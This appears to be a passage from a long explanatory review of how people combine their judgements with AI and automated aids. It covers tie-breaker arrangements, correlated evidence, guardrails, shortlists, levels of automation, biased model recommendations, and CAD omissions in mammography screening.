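Real people seem to switch less often than the doctor in the example. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. At those rates, the doctor's accuracy would be 0.845 with the better AI and 0.777 with the worse one. Switching less often reduces both the harm from a bad AI and the benefit from a good one. Similarly, in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 37.0% to only 49.8% when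 they saw the answers of an AI that was right about 76% of the time.

### Keeping the judgements separate

Berger and colleagues propose an alternative in which nobody sees the AI's answer before judging. One person and the AI each answer independently. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. If both people have accuracy p and all mistakes are independent,

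accuracy with a tie-breaker = pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

In the example, this gives 0.928 with the better AI and 0.832 with the worse one, both higher than the doctor's own 0.8. Under these assumptions, the arrangement beats one person alone whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

To test the tie-breaker arrangement, Berger and colleagues paired up people who had judged the same cases without help and worked out what each pair would have decided with the AI. It was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It also beat advice that came with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, a task people alone got right only 51.1% of the time.

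The arrangement doesn't stop more of the AI's mistakes, though. The table shows, in percentage points, how each arrangement changed accuracy compared with people who had no help.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | +5.5 | −5.3 |
| Tie-breaker | +15.9 | −17.2 |

Wrong AI answers did over three times as much harm with a tie-breaker as with advice. People tended to make mistakes in the same cases as the AI, so the second person rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time. The tie-breaker still did better than advice overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If these effects stayed the same, the tie-breaker would do worse than advice if the AI was right in less than about 53% of cases.

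It also uses more labour, since the second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The comparison is therefore partly one of two people against one, and it doesn't show whether two people who both saw the AI's advice would have done as well.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Doctors and AI systems often have both evidence and mistakes in common. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one result is available and it is positive, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient and their mistakes are independent, the chance is 83%.

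But suppose the AI uses the same X-ray as the doctor and always reaches the same conclusion. Its flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the flag as an independent second opinion will believe the chance is 83%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect, and cite experiments in which people made it.

They analyse it in a model where the doctor estimates a number, such as the severity of a disease. She starts from what is typical for patients and adds her own reading and the AI's estimate. Each source has a precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let b be the precision of the starting point, d that of the doctor's reading and m that of the AI's estimate. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the doctor already has. The mean squared errors are

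doctor alone: 1/(b + d)

AI alone: 1/(b + m)

doctor who ignores the overlap: 1/T + 2λm/T², where T = b + d + m

If all three precisions are 1 and the overlap is complete, the doctor's error is 0.5 without the AI and 0.56 with it. She should move halfway from the typical severity to what she observed, but with the AI she counts her reading twice and moves two thirds of the way.

The table shows who does best when b and d are both 1, so that an AI with a precision of 1 is exactly as good as the doctor.

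| Overlap | Doctor alone is best | Doctor with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | never | m below 2.19 | m above 2.19 |
| 0.6 | m below 0.40 | m from 0.40 to 1.21 | m above 1.21 |
| 0.9 | m below 1 | never | m above 1 |

If at least half of the AI's evidence is new to the doctor, its estimate helps her, however weak it is. If less than half is new, the estimate hurts her unless m is above (b + d)(2λ − 1), where λ is the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence she already has. When λ exceeds ½ + d/(2(b + d)), which is 0.75 here, she should either ignore the AI or let it decide.

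The doctor in this model knows exactly how accurate the AI is, so the harm comes from ignoring the overlap rather than from overestimating the AI's accuracy. If she allowed for the overlap, the AI's estimate could never make her worse off on average. Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, it will eventually do better alone unless people learn to use it well. They suggest training systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

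A doctor can more easily avoid counting the same evidence twice when the algorithm selects test results than when it recommends an answer. She can see whether a selected result is one she already has, but a recommendation combines all the evidence into one answer and may not show which evidence it used. With selected results, she can still count evidence twice if she treats correlated tests as independent.

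### Limits on the algorithm's decision

A human can also leave most decisions to the algorithm and overrule only extreme ones. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) gives an example in which software suggests a fuel price of $5.10 a gallon. The station manager knows that the station around the corner charges $4.80, so she sets a cap of $5.00. Her station then charges the software's price or the cap, whichever is lower.

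This kind of limit is called a guardrail. It can never do harm if the cap is at or above the best price, because it then only lowers prices that are too high. If the cap is too low, it can replace a good price with a worse one. The benefit is the average of

loss from the algorithm's choice − loss from the cap

over the cases where the cap takes effect, counting all other cases as zero.

Chen and colleagues derive a condition that guarantees the cap helps when it doesn't depend on the algorithm's data. Suppose the algorithm estimates a quantity by averaging n past observations, each with variance σ². The cap helps if its average squared error, in cases where it is too low, is at most σ²/(2n). If σ is 10, that limit is 1 with 50 observations and 0.01 with 5,000. As the algorithm gets more data, the human must set the cap more precisely to improve on it, so a fixed guardrail usually stops being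 useful if the algorithm's estimates approach the truth.

The software's estimates don't always approach the true values as it gets more training records. Suppose the true severity of a disease is between 0 and 10, but a tenth of the training records are 20 points too high. The software will overestimate every patient's severity by 2, however many records it has. Chen and colleagues prove that in a case like this, capping the estimates at 8 or more is safe, meaning it doesn't increase any patient's error. With a cap of 10, a patient whose severity is 9 gets an estimate of 10 instead of 11. A patient whose severity is 5 still gets a 7, because the cap affects only estimates above it.

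Guardrails can also miss errors from a model of the wrong form. In another of their examples, the software fits a straight line to a demand curve that is not straight. The most profitable price the manager has tried is 5, so she allows the software to go one step above or below it. The best price is 4, but the software calculates a price of about 5.05 from the fitted line. That is well within the manager's limits, so the guardrail changes nothing and the firm loses about 5% of its possible profit.

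### A shortlist

An algorithm can also limit the human's choices. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models an algorithm that ranks n options and passes the top k to a person, who must pick one of them. The algorithm makes the decision if k is 1, and the person decides alone if k is n. The goal is to choose the best option, such as the right diagnosis.

If the order of the shortlist doesn't influence the person, the algorithm's ranking affects her choice only by determining which options she sees. With a shortlist of two, for example, ranking the right diagnosis second instead of first does no harm. Similarly, when the algorithm selects tests, errors in its model have no effect unless they change which tests it selects.

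Donahue and colleagues mainly use the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings. The probability of a ranking is proportional to

e^(−φ × number of pairs in the wrong order)

where φ measures accuracy. At 0 every ranking is equally likely, and higher values make mistakes rarer.

With three options and a φ of 1, a person's own first choice is the best option 66.5% of the time. The table shows the model's results when she instead chooses between an algorithm's top two options, for algorithms of different accuracy.

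| Algorithm's φ | Algorithm alone picks the best option | Person picks it from the algorithm's top two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 63.0% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 73.3% |

When the person and the algorithm are equally accurate, the person does better choosing from the algorithm's shortlist than either does alone. If the algorithm instead ranks at random, its own accuracy falls by half, but the person's accuracy with the shortlist falls by only about a quarter. In this example, the shortlist beats both the person alone and the algorithm alone when the algorithm's own accuracy is between about 59% and 70%.

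A person choosing from a shortlist, unlike one given advice, can't pick an option that the algorithm left out. If the algorithm always left out the right diagnosis, she would always be wrong.

Donahue and colleagues prove that when the person and the algorithm are equally accurate, a shortlist of two always helps, for any number of options above two. They match each case where the person corrects the algorithm with a case where she rejects its right answer. Swapping the best option with the algorithm's first choice in both rankings turns the first case into the second. The swap removes one mistake from the algorithm's ranking and adds at least one to the person's. With equal accuracy, the correction is at least as likely as the matching rejection, and in some cases more likely.

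If the algorithm and the person differ in accuracy, it is better for the person to be the more accurate one, because she makes the final choice. In the last row of the table, the algorithm has a φ of 2 and the person has a φ of 1. Swapping these values would raise the result from 73.3% to 82.3%.

The result reverses if the algorithm's order influences her, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the extreme case, she takes that order as the truth and adds her own random mistakes. Donahue and colleagues prove that the shortlist is then always worse than the algorithm alone, whatever its length and however accurate she and the algorithm are. In the example where both are equally accurate, her success rate falls from 69.3% to 55.2%.

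They also simulated weaker anchoring with five options. A shortlist could still help if the anchoring was weak or the list was short, but sometimes letting the algorithm decide was best. Listing the options alphabetically might reduce the anchoring, since the person wouldn't see which one the algorithm preferred.

The model leaves out the effort of reading a long list. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) includes this effort for product recommendations, where a longer list is more likely to contain something the customer wants but takes longer to search.

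### Experiments with shortlists

In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's top two answers. On 122 low-confidence items, this raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, there was no sign that the shortlist made them less accurate on average (the change was +5.3 points, which was not statistically significant). People adopted the model's suggestion in 77.0% of cases where it was right and 61.0% where it was wrong, so they weren't very good at telling when it was wrong.

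*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested shortlists of actions in a game about fighting wildfires. At each step, an AI agent scored the possible actions, and the player could choose only from those that scored close enough to the best one. A setting ε between 0 and 1 determined how close. The agent made almost every choice when ε was near 0, and the player could choose any action when it was 1.

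The best setting depends on how people play, so Straitouri and colleagues searched for it with a program that tried different values and concentrated on the promising ones. They also added small random amounts to the scores so that a slight change in ε would change average results only slightly. In a study with 1,600 participants, people who used the system did about 30% better than people who played alone and over 2% better than the agent. The margin over the agent is small, but it shows that a less skilled human can improve on a strong algorithm by choosing among its better options.

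Other experiments use prediction sets, which are shortlists whose length can vary between cases. A common method, conformal prediction, uses past cases to choose the length so that the shortlist contains the right answer in, say, 95% of cases. This guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the past ones. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were more accurate with such sets than with a single suggested answer.

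Prediction sets can be strict, meaning people must choose from the set, or lenient, meaning they can also choose an answer outside it. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) uses data from an experiment with both kinds of set, in which people sorted noisy images into 16 categories. For each image, 16 participants each saw a set of a different size, from one category to all 16. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) summarises research in this area as finding that strict sets improve accuracy more than lenient ones.

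A strict set can still force a mistake on someone who would have been right without it. Suppose the sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, and a person who is right 80% of the time alone makes mistakes independently of the algorithm. In 4% of cases, the set will exclude the right answer she would have given. The sets are therefore worth using only if they correct her mistakes in more than 4% of cases. That threshold rises if the algorithm gets worse after its developers have chosen the length of the sets.

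## In experiments, do faulty systems do less harm when they inform than when they recommend?

Since at least 1990, researchers have run experiments on how people respond when an automated aid sometimes gives wrong advice. In several of these experiments, some participants had an aid that described the situation, while others had one that recommended what to do.

### Four stages of automation

Much of this research uses a framework from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It divides a task into four stages, each of which a person or a machine can carry out. For a doctor with a patient, they are:

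1. acquiring information, such as choosing tests and collecting the results
2. analysing it, such as working out a diagnosis from the results
3. selecting an action, such as a treatment
4. carrying it out, such as giving the drug

A machine can take over one stage completely and another only in part. At the third stage, for instance, it might list possible treatments, choose one unless the doctor objects, or choose without asking her. THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, automates much of the first three stages but leaves a person in control of the final action (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007, *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*).

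They call automation of the first two stages information automation, and automation of the last two decision automation. The original advice to designers was that reliable machines could take over most of the first two stages with few drawbacks, but a person should make the final choice when lives were at stake.

A selecting algorithm works at the first stage, and software that gives a doctor a diagnosis works at the second. These experiments would therefore count the diagnostic software as informing her, because she still has to choose the treatment. In the model of Noti and colleagues, it would be recommending or deciding, because the diagnosis is what the doctor has to produce. The difference matters because a diagnosis, unlike a selected test result, can be false.

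### Aids that are sometimes wrong

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe two experiments in which students did simulated military tasks. In the older one, by Crocoll and Coury (1990), participants had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. An aid either gave them information about an aircraft's status or recommended an identification. Its mistakes did more harm when it recommended an identification than when participants had to draw their own conclusions from the status information.

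Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a more realistic task. Participants saw a map of a battlefield with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. There were four versions of the aid, which showed:

- a list of possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distances between them
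- all the pairings, ranked
- the three best pairings
- the single best pairing

The list of facts counts as information automation, and the other three versions count as decision automation. The recommendations were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in another.

When the aid was right, it made participants' choices more accurate, and more specific recommendations helped more. Recommendations also made decisions much faster. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the list of facts.

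Even the ranked list did harm, although it only ordered the pairings and removed none. This fits Donahue and colleagues' finding that a shortlist can lose its advantage if its order influences the person choosing from it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that people given a list of facts keep evaluating each option themselves, while people given a recommendation may stop looking for alternatives and may not see the data behind it.

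A wrong recommendation did more harm when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. People seem to check a reliable aid less because they seldom catch it making a mistake. Following a system's output when it is wrong is called over-reliance. But the more reliable aid makes half as many mistakes, so it would do more harm in total only if each of its mistakes did more than twice as much harm.

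### Ice on the wings or on the tail

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 professional pilots each fly 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had none. The two kinds of icing call for different responses, and pilots can't always see the tailplane.

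Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it. The information was right 70% of the time.

Both displays helped when they were right. When the displays were wrong, pilots in both groups did worse than pilots with no display. The harm was greater with the command display, and also in unfamiliar icing conditions.

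Informing the pilots therefore reduced the harm from errors but didn't remove it. A pilot who believes a false report of ice on the wings can choose the wrong response without any recommendation. An algorithm that selects information can also leave a doctor worse off than no information would, but this happens when she misreads a true result it shows her.

Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields such as medicine and space flight, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Whether that is right depends on how much people gain from a recommendation when it is correct. Suppose they do better by B with a recommending aid than with an informing aid when both are right, and worse by C when both are wrong. If the aids are right in a share q of cases, recommending is better on average when

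qB > (1 − q)C

The table shows how large C has to be before informing is better.

| How often the aids are right | Informing is better on average if C is more than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 × B |
| 70% | 2.3 × B |
| 80% | 4 × B |
| 95% | 19 × B |

An aid that does less harm when it is wrong can still be the worse choice overall. If an aid is very reliable, informing is better than recommending only when the harm from a mistake is much greater than the benefit of an extra success. That may be the case when a mistake could mean a plane crash or a missed cancer. A command display could still be the better choice when an aircraft is about to stall and the pilot has no time to decide what to do.

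### When the aid stops working

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if a machine did more within a stage or took over later stages. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, treating differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. They calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which is 1 if performance was always better with more automation, −1 if it was always worse, and 0 if there was no consistent relationship.

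| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.337 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.242 |

More automation improved performance and reduced people's workload while it worked, but left them less able to cope without it. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. They found no degree of automation that provided these benefits without this risk.

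The effect seemed strongest when the machine went from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared conditions on either side of that boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it broke down, though only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation.

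The other limitation is that these measurements covered breakdowns in which the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand. A pilot whose display goes blank knows that she has lost it, and how well she copes depends on whether she has been following events and remembers what to do. She may not suspect anything if the display is wrong instead. The figure of −0.337 does not include any of the three experiments with wrong aids described above.

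The meta-analysis counted following bad advice as a sign of poor awareness of the situation. More automation reduced that awareness in five experiments, made no difference in four and improved it in two.

After a complete breakdown, a doctor who had used a selecting algorithm, rather than a deciding one, would still be in practice at making diagnoses, though perhaps not at choosing tests.

### Do the results apply to professionals?

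In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks that students can learn in a few hours. Only four of the 18 experiments had participants who weren't students. They list the results of those four and add their own experiment, in which licensed operators worked in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The table gives the tau for each experiment, with a dash where there is no result.

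| Participants | While the automation worked | After it broke down | Awareness of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their own field | −0.816 | – | 0 |
| Military personnel with some relevant expertise | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots in icing conditions | 1 | – | – |
| Nuclear plant operators | 0 | – | 1 |

More automation improved performance in only one of the five experiments. In the nuclear plant, it made operators more aware of the situation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis found on average. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the framework might predict results for simple tasks, but they see little evidence that it does for complex work. They also have doubts about the ranking method.

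They also doubt that "more" and "less" automation are useful categories for real systems, which combine many automatic functions. Several airlines tried to define a simple hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots, but gave up because pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in different combinations. At a workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

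Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to the researcher David Kaber, who defends the framework despite its conflicting results. He argues that it is handy, that researchers have nothing better to offer designers, and that more detailed models could make better predictions. They reply that a model that predicts badly isn't handy, and that nobody is likely to collect the enormous amount of data a more detailed model would need.

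They make a good case against using the degree of automation to predict how well people will perform in general. They offer less evidence on whether wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong information. Only one of the five experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the table omits the most relevant result from the experiment with pilots, which is how they performed when their displays were wrong. The pilots were professionals doing a realistic task, and their performance suffered more from wrong commands than from wrong status information. But each group had only nine pilots, so the result is weak evidence about doctors.

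### A biased model that recommends or describes

The best-known experiment to make this comparison with a machine-learning model is reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022). The participants were 438 clinicians from the United States and Canada and 516 people without medical expertise. Each read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man having a mental health emergency. For each call, participants had to either send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

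Each summary described the man as white or African-American. Some also said he was Muslim, while the others didn't mention religion. The experiment assigned these details at random, so any effect they had on decisions was a bias.

One group had no help, and the others had a language model that either was or wasn't biased towards calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. To create the bias, Adam and colleagues trained an existing model, GPT-2, on only 2,000 short sentences.

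The model's output came in two styles. The prescriptive version recommended that participants call for either police or medical help. The descriptive version either flagged the call for risk of violence or showed no flag.

The table shows how much each detail multiplied the odds that participants would call the police. A value of 1 means no bias, and statistically significant results are in bold.

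| Help from the model | Clinicians / non-experts in group | African-American: clinicians | African-American: non-experts | Muslim: clinicians | Muslim: non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 102 / 108 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| unbiased recommendation | 87 / 114 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| biased recommendation | 90 / 103 | **1.54** | **1.55** | **1.49** | **1.72** |
| unbiased flag | 80 / 94 | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
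| biased flag | 79 / 97 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Biased recommendations produced an odds ratio of roughly 1.54. This means that someone who would call the police for 30% of white men would call them for about 40% of African-American men in the same situations. The effect was no smaller for clinicians than for other people. Biased flags had no significant effect.

A significant result in one group but not in another doesn't prove that the two groups differ. A direct comparison of the odds ratios, using their published confidence intervals, shows a clear difference between recommendations and flags for Muslim men (p ≈ 0.03 for clinicians and 0.003 for non-experts). For African-American men, the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25 and 0.07).

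The evidence on how often participants followed the model is stronger. Clinicians' odds of calling the police were 2.82 times as high when the biased model recommended it, and non-experts' odds were 3.82 times as high. When the model flagged a risk of violence instead, the odds hardly changed (odds ratios of 0.87 for clinicians and 0.99 for non-experts).

But flags had less influence than recommendations even when the model was unbiased. An unbiased flag multiplied the odds of calling the police by 1.57 for clinicians and by 1.18 for non-experts (not statistically significant), compared with 2.74 and 2.87 for an unbiased recommendation. People who ignore a flag avoid its errors but also lose its benefits. The experiment measured bias, not whether participants made the right decisions, so it can't show which style is better overall.

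Clinicians seemed to follow the unbiased flags and ignore the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest this may be because the biased model flagged more calls than clinicians found reasonable. If so, the descriptive flags let clinicians judge the model as well as the caller.

They also caution that participants may have had biases that the experiment didn't detect. The summaries stated race and religion openly, for example by explaining that a man hadn't been drinking because he was a practising Muslim. A name or an accent might have affected participants differently.

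A flag differs from selected information, though, because it expresses the same output as the recommendation in different words, and participants had the whole summary either way. A biased algorithm that chose which parts of the summary to show might include a man's past threats when he was Muslim and leave them out when he wasn't. Every sentence would be true, so participants would have nothing to disbelieve, and the advantage of descriptive wording might not extend to selected information.

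### A description that is also an answer

A wrong description can do harm even if it doesn't recommend an action. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked 169 psychology students to decide from images of fictitious tissue samples whether patients had an invented disease. Each sample had 2,500 cells in two colours. For half the students, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the rule was reversed.

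About half the students also saw a label, supposedly from an AI, that marked each sample as positive or negative. The label was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mix of colours, 40% of one and 60% of the other. None of these appeared among the first ten samples, so that students would have time to start trusting the AI.

Students with the labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten samples, compared with 0.69 for students without the labels. The correct answer was visible in every image. Students who made more of these mistakes also tended to rate the AI as more accurate and more helpful.

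The label described the sample and didn't recommend a treatment, so it would count as information under the four-stage framework. But the students' task was to classify the sample, and the label gave them the answer. In the study by Adam and colleagues, participants who saw a flag still had to decide whether the risk was serious enough to involve the police. This may help explain why the label misled people and the flag didn't, although the tasks differed in many other ways. The comparison suggests that the amount of reasoning left to the person matters more than whether the output is phrased as a statement or an instruction.

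In a second experiment, with 199 participants, Vicente and Matute took the AI away after 60 samples and had everyone classify another 25 alone. People who had used the faulty AI went on making its mistakes. A doctor who learned by copying an algorithm's predictions could also pick up its errors.

### Answers from language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can give an explanation with their answer, or estimate how likely each possible answer is, which could help people notice mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which found that people made only partial use of an AI's correct answers, also tested whether these additions help.

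In one paper's first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation. They could change their own answer after each. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also reports an experiment in which 100 people, in five groups of 20, each solved ten such puzzles. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. People without help were right 24.6% of the time, while the groups that saw an AI answer averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%. When the AI was wrong, people who also saw a language model's explanation found the right answer in 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each option. The groups were small, and the differences between the kinds of help narrowly missed statistical significance (p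 = 0.055).

The results were different in an experiment with 80 people and questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
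| answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| answer and the language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanation helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. This was the only group that did better than the AI would have done alone. At these rates, people would still do better than the AI as long as it was right less than about 81% of the time.

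One possible reason is that a reader can check an argument about a logic question against its text, while finding an error in an explanation of a visual pattern may take as much work as solving the puzzle. Even with the best kind of help, people missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Every group with help saw the model's answer, so the experiment compares different ways of adding to a recommendation. To compare recommending with informing, one group would have to see the model's answer while another saw only the documents the model had found. The second group could still make mistakes if the model picked the wrong documents, but they wouldn't see a wrong answer before they started.

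### What a direct test would need

All the informing aids in these experiments gave people an interpretation, or facts that could be wrong, rather than only choosing which true facts to show. The experiments therefore support Noti and colleagues' theory only indirectly. They suggest that people stop more of a machine's errors when they have to do more of the reasoning themselves, but the doctor in the theory doesn't have to stop any errors, because the algorithm gives her no conclusions to reject.

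The errors also differ, because an aid that is right 80% of the time is wrong about only some cases, while an algorithm with a wrong coefficient makes the same mistake about a test for every patient. The labels in Vicente and Matute's experiment come closest to the second kind of error, because they were wrong for every sample with a particular mix of colours.

A direct experiment would show some doctors only the tests a faulty model selected, and show others the same faulty model's prediction too. The example with three tests shows what to expect in theory. The doctor gives test 1 a weight of 0.8 instead of the true 0.3, and the algorithm has the other two weights right. Suppose a doctor who gets a recommendation sees all three results, makes her own prediction and then moves halfway to the algorithm's. The table gives her mean squared error for different estimates of test 1's weight.

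| Algorithm's estimate of test 1's weight | Algorithm selects tests | Algorithm recommends a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.0925 | 0.063 |
| 0.39 | 0.0925 | 0.088 |
| 0.41 | 0.2525 | 0.094 |
| 0.8 | 0.2525 | 0.251 |
| 1.5 | 0.2525 | 0.723 |

An experiment that compared an accurate model with a single faulty one could favour either arrangement. Recommending would look much safer if the faulty estimate was 0.41, and selecting would if it was 1.5. The experiment would need to test several sizes of error to show whether doctors' mistakes jump at a threshold when the algorithm selects and grow steadily when it recommends. It would also need to measure how far doctors move towards the prediction, since they might discount a prediction as extreme as the last row implies.

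## How much harm is done when the algorithm leaves out something important?

An omission is a failure to show or flag something that mattered. In the model of Noti and colleagues, hiding a test adds at most the square of its true weight to the doctor's average error and doesn't change how she reads the other tests. In practice, the harm can be smaller than this if she notices the omission and finds the missing information, or larger if she assumes there was nothing to find.

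A doctor can't read the result of a test that nobody ordered. But many systems only direct her attention to some of the information and leave the rest visible, so she could still find what they missed. Experiments with such systems have measured how often people do find it.

### Cancers that the computer didn't mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places on a medical image. Older CAD systems did not offer a diagnosis. In breast screening, a trained reader looks at a woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts), checks the marked places and decides whether to recall her for more tests.

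In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what readers do when CAD misses a cancer. They used 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had marked ten of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places for eleven, and marked nothing for the other nine. Twenty British readers judged the cases with CAD and decided to recall the patient for only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers then gave 19 other readers the same films without the marks.

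| Type of case | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54%.

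Some of that gap may come from differences between the two groups, because Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign readers at random. The readers without CAD also did better on cancers that CAD marked correctly, where the marks should have helped the other group, and they recalled more healthy women. They may have been more willing to recall women in general. Subtracting their 9-point lead on correctly marked cancers from the 21-point gap leaves about 12 points as a rough estimate of the harm from missing marks.

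The readers with CAD had all taken part in an earlier trial of the same software. In each of that trial's sets of 60 cases, only one or two cancers had no marks, and at least three quarters of the unmarked cases were healthy, so it was sensible to find an unmarked film reassuring. In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers, but nobody told the readers, and some of them didn't notice. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful.

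Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have searched unmarked films less carefully, or they may have seen something doubtful and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. In the second case, they were using CAD as a diagnostic opinion, although its designers meant it only to show them where to look. A system meant to leave the judgement to a person can end up advising her if she assumes that whatever it leaves out is unimportant.

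*When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012) examined the first explanation by tracking the eyes of 47 people with no medical training while they searched artificial images for a target. In the first of two experiments, CAD marks improved detection overall, but people missed unmarked targets more often than they did without CAD. In the second, where the marks helped people identify objects rather than find them, such misses did not increase significantly. In both experiments, people with CAD looked at less of the image.

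The total harm also depends on how often the software misses something. In the earlier British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without CAD, and on average it made no significant difference. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* and found opposite effects in less and more skilled readers. For the 44 less skilled readers, CAD raised the chance of recalling one of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct decisions out of 1,980. For the six most skilled, it lowered the chance of recalling one of the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points, or about 13 fewer correct decisions out of 90. The analysis was exploratory and six readers are very few, but the pattern makes sense because the best readers have the least to gain from marks on easy cancers.

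CAD spread quickly despite such doubts. By 2010, American readers used it for about 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*. Yet large studies of screening records found no significant improvement in accuracy. The review attributes this mostly to false marks, one or two per case, rather than to cancers left unmarked.

### Screening with current AI

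Newer systems are much better at finding cancers. The largest test of one, the Swedish MASAI trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

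The main outcome, interval cancers, was close to a direct measure of omission. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Some were visible on the original images, and others grew later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

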